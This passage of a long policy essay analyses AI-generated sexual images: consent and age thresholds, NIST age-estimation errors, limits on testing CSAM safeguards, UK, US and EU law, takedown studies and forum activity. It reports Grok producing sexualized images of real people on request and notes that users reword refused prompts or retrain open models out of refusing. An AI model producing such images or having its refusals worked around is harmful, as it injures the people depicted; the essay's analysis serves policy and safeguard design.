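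If L is 50 times B, p must exceed 50/51, or about 98%. If L is 10 times B, the threshold is 91%, and if the two are equal, it is 50%.

Nobody has measured these quantities, and the figure of 50 is only an illustration. A high ratio is plausible for nude images, because a woman who is refused a synthetic nude of herself can probably get one another way, while a woman whose colleague circulates one may lose her job or her peace of mind. Many images made without consent never leave the maker's laptop, which lowers the average harm. The ratio is probably lower for swimsuit edits, so a model could accept weaker evidence of consent for them.

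Raising the ratio from 50 to 100 moves the threshold only from 98% to 99%, but it halves the number of unconsented images a provider can accept for each consented one.

The formula also allows one person's gain to offset another's loss. The people who wanted the image benefit, while someone who had no say is harmed. Anyone who thinks this trade is unfair will want a higher threshold than the formula gives.

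### Fifty-seven first-person requests

The Delft study of Grok gives a rough idea of p when a model complies without asking about consent. Grok supplied a sexualized image in 1,526 conversations, and users presented themselves as the person depicted in 57 of them (3.7%). If those 57 requests were consensual and the rest were not, complying with all 1,526 would be worthwhile only if each consensual image did about 26 times as much good as each nonconsensual image did harm.

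This is a poor estimate of how often people who ask for such images have consent. The sample contains only requests that Grok fulfilled in public, and someone who wants a nude of themselves has good reason to ask in private. Fontana and colleagues were looking for abuse, so their screening may have left out some openly consensual requests. They also could not verify who the users were or whether anyone had consented.

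But the estimate would have to be far off to change the conclusion for nude images. To reach the 98% threshold, the person depicted would need to have consented in about 1,440 of the 1,469 conversations where the user wrote about someone else.

### When a claim of consent unlocks the image

A provider could instead serve only users who say they are the person in the picture. Grok's users had little reason to lie about this, because Grok also made images of other people, so perhaps all 57 claims were true. If Grok had required the claim, the users behind the other 1,469 requests would have had a reason to make it too. If they had made it in a tenth of those requests, there would have been 147 false claims alongside the 57 true ones. The probability of consent given a claim would then have fallen to 28%, well below the 98% threshold, which allows only one false claim.

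A typed claim is weak evidence because anyone can make one, and the people who most want a picture of someone else have the strongest reason to do so. Follow-up questions don't help much, since a former partner can answer most questions about the person's life. A provider could make lying riskier by requiring a signed declaration from an account tied to a verified name. That would deter some users, but probably not enough to reach 98%.

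Users are more credible when what they say counts against their request, as when they openly state malice. A model should believe a user who says that the person depicted has not agreed, or that the person in a photograph is 16, but be much more sceptical of a user who says that the person is 22.

### What verified consent would need

A reliable consent check would have to establish who is agreeing and to what, and let them change their mind.

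A service would first need to connect a living adult to the face in the photograph. It could ask for a live recording, compare it with the picture and check an identity document for age. It would also need to detect fakes held up to the camera. Hanaoka (2025) makes the same point about age checks in *FATE*, a presentation on age-estimation tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Even a perfect match shows only that the right person was there, and a controlling partner could be standing beside them. The service should therefore contact the person separately, through their own account, and give them time to refuse, although this still wouldn't protect someone who is afraid of what will happen if they do.

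She would then have to approve a description of the particular image in advance, because by the time she sees a preview the image already exists.

If she later withdraws her consent, the service can stop generating pictures of her, but it can't retrieve files that her partner has downloaded. The service should tell her this before she agrees.

Such a system would have to be very accurate. Suppose every request in the Delft sample went through the check, all 57 first-person requests were genuine, and the check passed 95% of them. To stay above the 98% threshold, it could pass only one of the other 1,469 requests, so it would have to stop more than 99.9% of them. If only a tenth of those other requests reached the check, it would still have to stop about 99.3% of the ones that did.

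It would also create a sensitive record of people's faces and who wanted nude pictures of themselves. A leak would harm the people the check is meant to protect. A provider could keep less data, but then it would have less evidence of consent to show a regulator. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a specialist service whose customers are mostly the people depicted, but they are harder to justify for a general chatbot, where few users want such images.

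### Measured errors in age estimation

Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) test age-estimation software on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. Their NIST report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, was last updated in August 2025.

For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration-office photographs, the average error ranged from 2.2 years for the best of 33 algorithms to 5.9 for the worst. Poorer pictures led to larger errors. One company's algorithm was wrong by an average of 3.4 years in the office photographs and 5.6 in webcam pictures taken at the border.

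NIST measures how often software mistakes a child for an adult, which average error doesn't show. It borrows a policy from shops that sell alcohol, which ask for proof of age from anyone who looks younger than a cut-off well above the legal age. The table gives the share of minors in the office photographs that each of four algorithms placed at or above such a cut-off.

| Algorithm | 14-year-olds, cut-off 25 | 17-year-olds, cut-off 25 | 17-year-olds, cut-off 28 |
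|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia-002 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Regula-000 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Yoti-003 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| Hzailu-001 | 24.6% | 52.2% | 26.3% |

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 the lowest error rate at a cut-off of 25 was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. If this is the same measure, the best result had barely changed.

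The errors also differ between groups. The Yoti algorithm in the table estimated that 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 were 25 or over, compared with 0.8% of boys. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard against sexualized images, because most of their targets are women and girls. Another algorithm made the same mistake with about 4% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa but almost none born in Eastern Europe.

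An earlier photograph of the same person at a known age can make an age estimate more accurate. Having such a photograph cut one algorithm's average error from 3.0 years to 2.0, according to Hanaoka. A model might have dated photographs of an actor to compare, but it won't have any of a user's classmate.

### Choosing a cut-off

Suppose a model's age estimates are right on average and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 years. For someone who has just turned 17, 1% of estimates will be more than 2.33 standard deviations too high, or above about 24 (17 + 2.33 × 3). To miss fewer than 1% of such people, the model must refuse to sexualize anyone who looks under 24. For someone about to turn 18, the cut-off rises to 25.

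With a cut-off of 24, the model would turn away many adults, including 91% of 20-year-olds, half of 24-year-olds and 9% of 28-year-olds.

Even this calculation is probably optimistic, judging by the NIST results. A standard deviation of 3 years corresponds to an average error of about 2.4 years, which is close to the best algorithms' performance on the office photographs. If errors of that size were normally distributed, fewer than 1% of 17-year-olds would appear to be 25 or over, but the best algorithm in the August 2025 report estimated that 1.9% of them were. Large overestimates are evidently more common than a normal distribution implies, and errors also vary between groups. Interpolating between the results for 25 and 28 gives an actual 1% cut-off of about 27, even for the best algorithms.

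Age is likely to be even harder to estimate from users' pictures. The people in NIST's photographs mostly faced the camera, and NIST did not test the effect of cosmetics or disguises. A user may upload a filtered selfie or a dark picture from a party. The model also needs to check its own output, because an edit can make an adult look younger.

An age check that misses 1% of 17-year-olds would pass about 100 of them if users uploaded pictures of 10,000 different 17-year-olds. The check is therefore useful as an extra barrier, but it is a poor reason to comply with a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

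Other evidence can override an age estimate based on appearance. If the person in a picture is wearing a school uniform, or the user mentions her school year, the model should refuse even if her face looks 30. Identifying someone doesn't always establish their age in a picture either. A model may correctly identify a singer who is now 32 but fail to detect that the uploaded photograph shows her at 15.

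### Recognising a real person

The blanket rule is easiest to apply to an uploaded photograph. Most realistic pictures of people show real people, so a model can treat them all that way. It will sometimes refuse to edit a portrait of someone who doesn't exist, but this does the user little harm. Trying to judge whether the person is real would be riskier, since even the Delft researchers sometimes disagreed about that. They also sometimes disagreed about whether the original and edited pictures showed the same person.

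Names are harder to judge. The model that Fontana and colleagues used to identify public figures got the name right 84.9% of the time. Under a blanket rule, confusing one actress with another doesn't matter, because the model should refuse both requests. Treating a real person as invented is the more serious mistake. Thousands of women are called Anna Kowalska, and a novelist may have invented another. If the user calls her "my manager", the model should assume that she is real. A chapter outline and a list of characters suggest that she is fictional.

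The earlier formula can help here too. If a consented depiction of a real person is unlikely, a model should comply only if the probability that the person is real is below B/(B + L). For a realistic nude, L might be 50 times B, which puts the limit at about 2%. For a written love scene, L might be only 5 times B, which raises the limit to about 17%.

A generated face can also resemble a real person nobody asked for. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing guidance in England and the United States doesn't specify how close a resemblance must be to make someone identifiable, or whether software has to reach the same decision as a human investigator. Software can measure how similar two faces are, but its scores don't always match human judgement. Hatef Otroshi Shahreza and Sébastien Marcel, whose work Mai and colleagues discuss,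 used such scores to match synthetic faces to real ones in the training data. Human reviewers found that some of the matches contained no visible face, and they disagreed about others.

Comparing every generated face with a large database would make this worse. If the software wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million and the database held 100 million people, each invented face would produce about 100 false matches. The provider would also have to collect the faces of people who had never used its service. A blanket rule is much more workable if it depends on whom the user asked to depict, and if outputs are compared only with the uploaded photograph and a list of well-known people.

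Forensic researchers have studied tattoos, skin marks, and knuckle and vein patterns as ways to identify people, but Mai and colleagues consider it unclear whether these remain reliable in synthetic images. A model that checks only faces could miss a picture that a woman's friends would recognise from her tattoo.

### Why age safeguards are hard to test

Researchers can use volunteers to test safeguards for adults, as the Reuters reporters did when they gave Grok their own photographs. They can also run automated audits. Mai and colleagues report that Alaa Daffalla, Sarah Chao and Eric Zeng asked 155 face-swapping services to put faces into nude images, and that 70% complied.

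Most people can't lawfully run a comparable test of whether a model will sexualize a child, because if the safeguard fails, the tester has produced illegal material.

*Position*, a 2026 paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, describes who can access CSAM, train models on it or generate it under US law. AI developers generally can't do any of these things, apart from narrow exceptions for detection work. Hotlines such as NCMEC can hold the material and use it to train detection software, but they can't generate more of it to test an image model. Law enforcement agencies can do all of these things but may lack the money or the technical expertise.

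Developers can obtain digital fingerprints of known CSAM and use them to find copies. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, so this method doesn't show whether a model can produce new CSAM.

Many developers therefore test with proxies, which are lawful requests that resemble the prohibited ones in some respect, and some avoid testing altogether. Kale and colleagues used a harmless proxy to study whether removing abusive images from the training data is enough. They trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none of blond people wearing glasses. The models could still generate blond people wearing glasses. A model might combine what it has learned about children and about adult nudity in the same way, even if its developer has removed every abusive image.

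That experiment is good evidence of a general mechanism, but it can't show how often a particular product fails. Mai and colleagues warn that a model may represent the prohibited material differently from the proxy, so researchers could overstate how well a safeguard works or miss a serious weakness.

Some parts of a safeguard are easier to test. A developer can disconnect the image generator and check whether the filter in front of it blocks written requests, though this doesn't show what the generator would do if a request got through. Researchers have also found a way to detect add-on files that specialise an image model for CSAM. They feed random noise through the model and classify its internal activity, without generating any pictures. This doesn't measure how reliably an ordinary model refuses.

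Age estimation has a similar gap, because NIST tests it on photographs from official records and the results may not carry over to sexualized images of 17-year-olds. A hotline could help a developer check a detector on real material under secure conditions, but it couldn't run the same check on the image generator.

### Britain's testing defence

Most companies have had to use testing methods that AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes as indirect and imperfect. The UK has legislated to allow some direct testing. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a "technology testing defence", under which the government can authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce illegal material. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers can also permit these organisations to possess CSAM generators for purposes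 such as finding out what the generators can do. The defence covers more than CSAM. The minister's account of the proposal, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), also lists non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography.

The provision has commenced, but Mai and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it was not yet operational because the government still had to set up the arrangements for authorised testing. AISI expects to help design the conditions with the Home Office, industry, child-safety organisations, law enforcement and academics. Only a few organisations will be authorised.

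The United States has no equivalent exemption, so a company permitted to test a model in London would still have to keep that work, and any images it produced, away from its American offices.

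## Gaps in enforcement

Before a synthetic nude reaches an audience, a company must supply a tool, a user must make the image and a platform must host it. The law could target any of these steps, but no jurisdiction in the table covers all three well.

| Stage, for images of adults | United States, federal law | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the tool | No specific offence | Crime, up to 3 years in prison | Ban on systems that are built for it or lack safeguards |
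| Making the image in private | No offence | Crime, magistrates' court only | Outside the AI Act; depends on national law |
| Sharing it | Crime, up to 2 years | Crime | National law; every state must have an offence by June 2027 |
| Hosting it | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Duties under the Online Safety Act | Duties under the Digital Services Act |

### Tools in the United States and England

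Congress did not make it a crime to supply a nudification tool. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has instead applied the TAKE IT DOWN Act's platform rules to the companies that offer these tools. In May 2026 it sent warning letters to 12 of them because they appeared to give people no way to request the removal of images (FTC, 2026). In its template letter, the FTC treats each company as a "covered platform". The term covers most sites and apps where users can post content, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Act also covers businesses that regularly publish or make available non-consensual intimate images, which describes nudification services better.

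A removal process does little to restrict the tool that makes the pictures. It helps a woman who finds her picture on a website, but a nudification service usually sends the picture only to its customer, and the woman depicted may never learn which service made it. On a literal reading, the service could comply by adding a removal form and keep selling nudes. A general chatbot that returns pictures in a private conversation may not be a covered platform at all. Grok's replies on X are easier to cover because they are public posts on a social network.

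State and city officials have tried to target the tools more directly. Minnesota's ban is on hold while xAI's appeal continues. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* reports that in July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudification apps from their stores. Officials could also pressure other intermediaries. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies 11 kinds of technology that support AI-generated intimate images, including search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors. It argues that uncoordinated action against one app or website lets another replace it.

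In England and Wales, prosecutors can charge the supplier of an intimate-image generator under a new offence of making or supplying one. The Home Office published guidance for police on the offence on 15 October 2026 (*Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, 2026). The guidance is non-statutory, so the courts will have to decide what counts as "all reasonable steps" for a company that relies on that defence. The offence will also be easier to enforce against a developer in Leeds than against an anonymous website run from abroad.

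### The provider's duty in the EU

The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A general-purpose image generator's compliance depends mainly on whether its safeguards are reasonable and adequate.

According to the regulation's explanatory passages, reprinted in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, those safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also account for foreseeable workarounds that don't require "significant technical modification". A provider therefore has to prepare for users who reword a refused request, but probably not for someone who retrains the model.

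The state-of-the-art test lets a regulator compare competing products. When Reuters tested Grok in January 2026, rival chatbots refused the same or very similar prompts. If the ban had applied then, xAI would have struggled to argue that nothing better was available.

According to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026), national authorities supervise the ban and the Commission's AI Office coordinates them. Germany's supervisor is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has reportedly received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. The amended Act also puts some AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, possibly including chatbots that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

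Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. This is a serious threat to a company like Google but much less of one to a nudification site with no known owner. Authorities may have to ask app stores or hosting companies to cut such a site off. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, so providers don't yet have final official guidance on which safeguards are enough.

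The platform that hosts the images has separate duties. Fontana and colleagues note that in early 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, partly over the risk of sexually explicit images made with Grok.

### Modified open models

Developers of open models publish the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and change them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 it analysed more closely, 96% targeted women. The targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with small followings.

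During the EU negotiations, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned against making open-model developers liable for every conceivable misuse, fearing that this would hold back research and leave the market to a few large companies. The adopted rules take account of that concern. Köver explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as if it were a new system. When people get around the safeguards, the original developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the model. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have.

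This division of responsibility is fair but hard to enforce. Many people who modify models use pseudonyms, and identifying each one would take far more staff than any national authority is likely to have. The sites that host the modified models are much easier to find. CivitAI, the largest host in the *Deepfakes on Demand* data, updated its policies as the TAKE IT DOWN Act approached.

The ban on use doesn't apply to private users, so a man in Lyon who runs a modified model at home to make nudes of his neighbour does not breach it. Whether he commits a crime depends on French law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making such an image and then publishing it, if this is likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't require them to criminalise making an image and keeping it.

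### Private making in England

English law does cover a man who creates an intimate image at home, but the offence is summary-only, which means that only a magistrates' court can try it. This limits the sentence and also rules out a charge of attempt, because the general law of attempts applies only to offences that the Crown Court can try. So a man who asks an AI tool for a nude of his neighbour has not committed attempted creation if the tool refuses. The usual power to get a search warrant for evidence has the same restriction, which is a problem when the only evidence may be on the suspect's laptop. Police can still get a warrant if they suspect a more serious crime, such as making indecent images of children.

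Prosecutors normally have to start a summary case within six months of the offence, and many victims would not know about an image by then. Parliament relaxed the limit for this offence, giving prosecutors six months from when they have enough evidence, as long as they start the case within three years of the image being made.

The creation offence is only ten months old, so older offences give a better idea of how often a report leads to a charge. Figures that the domestic-abuse charity Refuge obtained from 24 police forces in England and Wales show 13,860 recorded intimate-image offences from January 2019 to July 2022, of which about 4% led to a charge or summons. The rate may rise now that prosecutors no longer have to prove an intention to cause distress. But those figures mostly concern images that someone had shared or threatened to share, so the victim knew about them. Images that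 the creator keeps private will be harder to detect.

### American prosecutions and seizures

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). He had harassed former partners with threats and with real and AI-generated sexual images, and had also contacted their mothers. Local police had arrested him once, but he continued the harassment.

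In September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. The single charge of publishing forgeries of adults carries at most two years, so at least 13 of the 15 years must rest on the other crimes rather than the new law.

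By July 2026, 14 months after the Act became law, Beck could identify three people whom federal prosecutors had charged under it. The other two are also accused of publishing on a large scale. Prosecutors say that one man's page on a pornography site had at least 2.1 million visits, and that the other man published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women and girls, with some images made from yearbook pictures. Beck doubts that the Act will help as much in isolated cases, such as a former boyfriend who makes a few images of one woman. Federal prosecutors have limited time and tend to choose cases with many victims, so isolated cases will probably be left to local police and state law, if anyone pursues them.

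Authorities have also seized websites. In June 2026, US officials took over CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. It was the first domain seizure under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. French police also arrested a man in Nice on French charges. In September, the Manhattan district attorney announced the seizure of 12 sites that used the likenesses of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). A month later, the FBI and French authorities seized two more sites that carried CSAM and deepfakes, and arrested a 25-year-old suspected administrator (Johnson, 2026, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*).

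A seizure can take down a huge collection at once, which no number of individual removal requests is likely to do. But it doesn't delete the copies visitors have saved.

### The 48-hour removal duty

The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026 and also covers identical copies the platform knows about. The FTC (2026) began enforcing it that day and opened a website for complaints. A platform can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

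Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the law's deadline and found a way to report synthetic images on all but Apple's App Store. Some of the reporting forms were hard to find, and Bluesky appeared to require an account. Indicator did not check whether platforms acted on the reports they received.

A victim has to find the image before she can report it, and she often can't see what people share in private groups or disappearing messages. A cropped or recoloured copy is no longer identical to the original, so she may need to file another request. If the platform ignores her, she can report the platform to the FTC (2026), but the Act does not let her sue it. A penalty paid months later would go to the government.

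The TAKE IT DOWN Act may also cause platforms to remove too much. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and immunity for good-faith mistakes encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries about false reports against trans people and against sex workers who consented to their pictures. Unlike copyright law, the Act has no procedure for users to contest a removal. Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with X facing few consequences because it is close to the Trump administration.

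### Two ways to report an image on X

The best evidence that legal pressure changes what platforms do predates the Act. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people on X. Posing as the people shown, they reported 25 under X's non-consensual nudity policy and 25 as copyright infringement.

| Type of report | Images removed | Time | Effect on the five accounts that posted them |
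|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | 25 of 25 | Within 25 hours | Temporary suspension |
| Non-consensual nudity | 0 of 25 | No removal in 21 days | None |

The sample is small and covers one platform, but chance can't plausibly explain a split of 25 to 0. The people depicted were fictional in both groups, so that can't explain the difference either. The most likely explanation is that American copyright law gives platforms a strong legal reason to remove material quickly, whereas X faced no comparable penalty for ignoring its own nudity policy.

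Copyright is a poor remedy for most victims. The photographer usually owns the rights, so a woman can claim them in a selfie but not in a picture her former partner took. Her claim is even less certain if a stranger generated the image. She must also give her full name and address to request a takedown. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that Congress designed the takedown procedure to protect copyright holders.

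The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to act on the kind of report that X ignored. Li told the University of Michigan that this part of the Act "could work", but that survivors must still search for the images and start again whenever one reappears (Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). Results may also be weaker than in the copyright group, because a copyright owner can take a platform to court, while the Act's removal duty depends on whether the FTC decides to enforce it.

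### Three forums after the House vote

The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for synthetic sexual images, closed after a service provider cut it off. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened next on 4chan and two other forums, which they call Websites A and B to avoid sending them visitors.

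The researchers estimated how active each deepfake section would have been without the vote and the closure. They combined other pornographic sections of the same forum into a weighted average that was similar to the deepfake section's activity before the vote, then compared the two afterward. As a check, they repeated the analysis for each ordinary section. A rank of 1 in the table means that the deepfake section departed from its estimate more sharply than any ordinary section did.

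| Forum and activity | Average weekly difference from the estimate | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, newly active contributors of such posts | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 |
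| 4chan, posts on the adult requests board | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

The study found no sign that the vote and the closure suppressed activity on these forums. Some users presumably moved there from MrDeepfakes, but the increase looks too large for that to explain all of it. MrDeepfakes averaged roughly 134 posts a week (48,734 over about seven years), and the increase on Website A alone was more than five times that.

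Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also write that the Act's passage caused increases, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Image generators were improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased posting in deepfake sections but not in the ordinary sections used for comparison. On Website A, the increase began in March, before the House vote. On Website B, the "AI-generated" tag also covers pictures of invented people, and the two tags closer to real people showed no significant change. 4chan had been offline for 11 days just before the vote. Its comparison also included only ten sections, so any one of them would rank first by chance one time in ten.

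The data also end on 30 September 2025, before the removal duty applied and before anyone had been convicted, so they show what happened after Congress passed a criminal law but not what happens when authorities enforce it.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that some forum users knew the Act covers platforms and people who share images, but not people who teach others to make them, promote the tools or request a picture. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and classified 86.1% as requests for synthetic sexual images, often of girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Posting such a request about an adult who has not consented is now an offence in England.

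### What refusals can prevent

An AI refusal works before a sexualized image of an adult exists and while no one but the user is involved, which is when American federal law is weakest. It works even if the victim never finds out about the request.

How much harm a refusal prevents depends on what the user does next. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and access to over 100 web-based models, so a refusal from any one of them would hardly have slowed him down. Someone who types a request under a classmate's photograph on X may be easier to deter, because if Grok refuses, that person has to find another tool, upload the photograph and post the result separately. Most of the users whom Fontana and colleagues identified had produced only one confirmed image, which is consistent with many of them acting on impulse but doesn't show how many would have given up after a refusal.

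Refusals offer much less protection in open models because users control the software. Users can switch off a filter, and they can often train the model out of refusing. Removing sexual images from the training data is harder to reverse, but people can still train the model on such images later, as they have with thousands of modified models.

Moving users to open models also makes enforcement harder. A hosted service can keep records that link a request to an account, and police can ask for them. A model on a laptop may leave evidence only on that laptop, which English police may be unable to search if the offence is summary-only. Providers therefore have a good reason to preserve evidence of serious or repeated attempts. This doesn't justify making the images, because complying would add a victim in every case where the user would otherwise have given up.

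## Requests on which the rules and the laws disagree

The table applies the three refusal rules and three bodies of law to nine requests. Seven are for realistic images, one is for a caricature and one is for text. Each rule column assumes that the model follows only that rule and knows the facts. The US column shows whether publishing the result is a federal crime, the English column whether making it is a crime, and the EU column whether the AI Act's ban covers it.

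| Request | Consent rule | Age rule | Blanket rule | US federal law | English law | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult asks for a nude image of themselves | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Lawful | Lawful | Not covered, given explicit consent |
| A user says their partner agreed to a nude image | Allow if true | Allow | Refuse | Crime if the partner did not agree to publication and harm is intended or results | Crime unless the partner agreed or the user reasonably believed so | Covered without the partner's explicit consent |
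| A 17-year-old asks for a sexualized image of themselves | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Exempt from the TAKE IT DOWN Act; crime if it is CSAM | Crime if indecent | Covered if it is CSAM |
| A consenting adult asks to look under 18 in a sexual image | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Crime if obscene; otherwise probably a defence | Crime if indecent | Unsettled, probably covered |
| A celebrity in swimwear | Refuse without consent | Allow | Refuse | Not covered | Unsettled; crime if clearly sexual and without consent | Not covered |
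| A nude caricature of a politician | Refuse without consent | Allow | Refuse | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Written erotica naming a living adult | Refuse without consent | Allow | Refuse | Not covered by image laws | Not covered by image laws | Probably not covered |
| A nude image of a dead adult | No clear answer | Allow | Refuse | Unsettled | Unsettled, probably not covered | Probably not covered |
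| A nude image of an invented adult who resembles a real one | Allow if accidental | Allow | Allow if accidental | Crime only if the publisher knows whom it shows | Not covered if accidental | Not covered if accidental |

On its own, the consent rule would give a 17-year-old a sexualized image of themselves, which all sides agree a model must refuse.

### A 17-year-old who asks for an image of herself

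The TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts people who publish an intimate image of themselves, with no age limit. If a 17-year-old posts a synthetic nude of herself, the exemption protects her only from charges under that Act. The Act does not limit "any other relevant law", and it lists one of the main CSAM statutes as an example. If the image shows sexually explicit conduct, it can still be child pornography, because she is an identifiable minor. The exemption also covers only the person depicted, so it does not permit a company to make the image for her.

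American state courts have considered whether minors can be guilty of distributing CSAM of themselves. In *State v. Gray* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a 17-year-old boy who had texted an explicit photograph of himself to an adult. Maryland's highest court reached a similar result in *In re S.K.* (2019), in the case of a 16-year-old girl who had sent a video of herself to friends. Both courts found no exception in the statutes for the person depicted.

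England's *Protection of Children Act 1978* also makes it an offence for "a person" to make an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, and states no exception for pictures of oneself. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution, so a teenager who made a picture of herself is unlikely to be charged, but the Act does not rule it out.

Her agreement would not protect an older partner either. The Court of Appeal case *DM, R. v* (2011) concerned a 22-year-old man who was acquitted of raping a 17-year-old neighbour but convicted of taking indecent photographs of her. On the photograph charges, the jury had to decide only whether he took the pictures deliberately, whether they were indecent and whether she was under 18. The judges held that he could lawfully have sex with a 17-year-old but had no right to make her "the subject of pornography".

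He had asked the court to extend the exception for couples in an enduring family relationship to cover a one-night stand. The court refused, partly because judges would then have to examine how and why someone took each photograph. An AI model is much worse placed than a judge to examine this.

EU member states may make an exemption for young people's private, consensual images, but it is unclear whether this counts as a "without right" defence to the AI Act's ban on CSAM. Even if it does, it covers only private use by the people involved, not a hosted image service.

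A consent rule must therefore count only an adult's agreement. The model should still treat the 17-year-old as someone who may need help, because another person may be pressuring her for the picture. If the provider simply banned her account, she would lose that help.

### Adults who ask to look younger

Suppose a 25-year-old woman uploads her own photograph and asks for a sexual image in which she looks 15. She is an adult, she consents and no child is involved, so the model has a reason to refuse only if it follows a rule about how old the person in the image looks.

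In England, apparent age determines which law applies. The offence of creating an intimate image, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, covers an image only if the predominant impression is that the person is 18 or over. If the predominant impression is of a child, the image is a pseudo-photograph of a child. A woman can lawfully make a synthetic nude of herself in which she looks 25, but she commits a crime if she makes an indecent one in which she looks 15, regardless of her consent or actual age.

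Oddly, this means an accurate synthetic nude of a 22-year-old who naturally looks 17 could be a crime, even though she can legally photograph herself naked because a real photograph of an adult does not show a child. She has more reason to object to a refusal than the woman who asked to look 15, since she only wants a picture of herself as she is. The model should still refuse, because it usually can't confirm her age.

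American law is more lenient. The 25-year-old would probably have a defence to a child-pornography charge because nobody used an actual minor to make the image, though she could still face charges if it were obscene. The defence would fail if she had given the model a photograph of herself at 15 to work from, because she would then legally count as the minor in the image.

As with the 17-year-old, it is unclear whether a national exemption, here for people who were in fact adults, would affect the ban in the EU's AI Act. A provider should therefore assume that the ban applies.

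Britain also plans to criminalise some pornography in which real adults pretend to be children. The government announced this in an April 2026 press release, *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography*. Section 107 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which is not yet in force, will make it an offence to possess or publish an explicit, realistic image of sexual activity if a reasonable person would think that the participants are real and that one of them "is, or is pretending to be, under 16". The maximum sentence is three years for possession and five for publication. The offence does not apply if it would be "fanciful" to think the person was really under 16, as with a 50-year-old in a school uniform.

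Adults who took part in the activity will have a defence if they keep the recording or share it only with each other. The defence requires that the person "directly participated in the act portrayed", which is hard to apply to an AI-generated image because the act never took place. A couple might therefore be able to keep a film of themselves but not a synthetic version of the same scene.

The case for allowing the 25-year-old's request is that adults may pretend what they like in private. However, anyone who later found the image could not tell it from CSAM, and the model can't be sure that the uploaded photograph shows the user or that she is 25. Once England's offence of supplying a CSAM generator comes into force, a provider that offered this as a feature could also face charges, with a sentence of up to five years in prison.

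### The partner who is said to have agreed

English law protects a user who reasonably believed that his partner consented to an image, but for the offence of requesting one, the partner must also agree to the request itself and to the people who receive it. A woman who lets her husband make a synthetic nude of her on his own computer has not necessarily agreed that he can commission one from a stranger.

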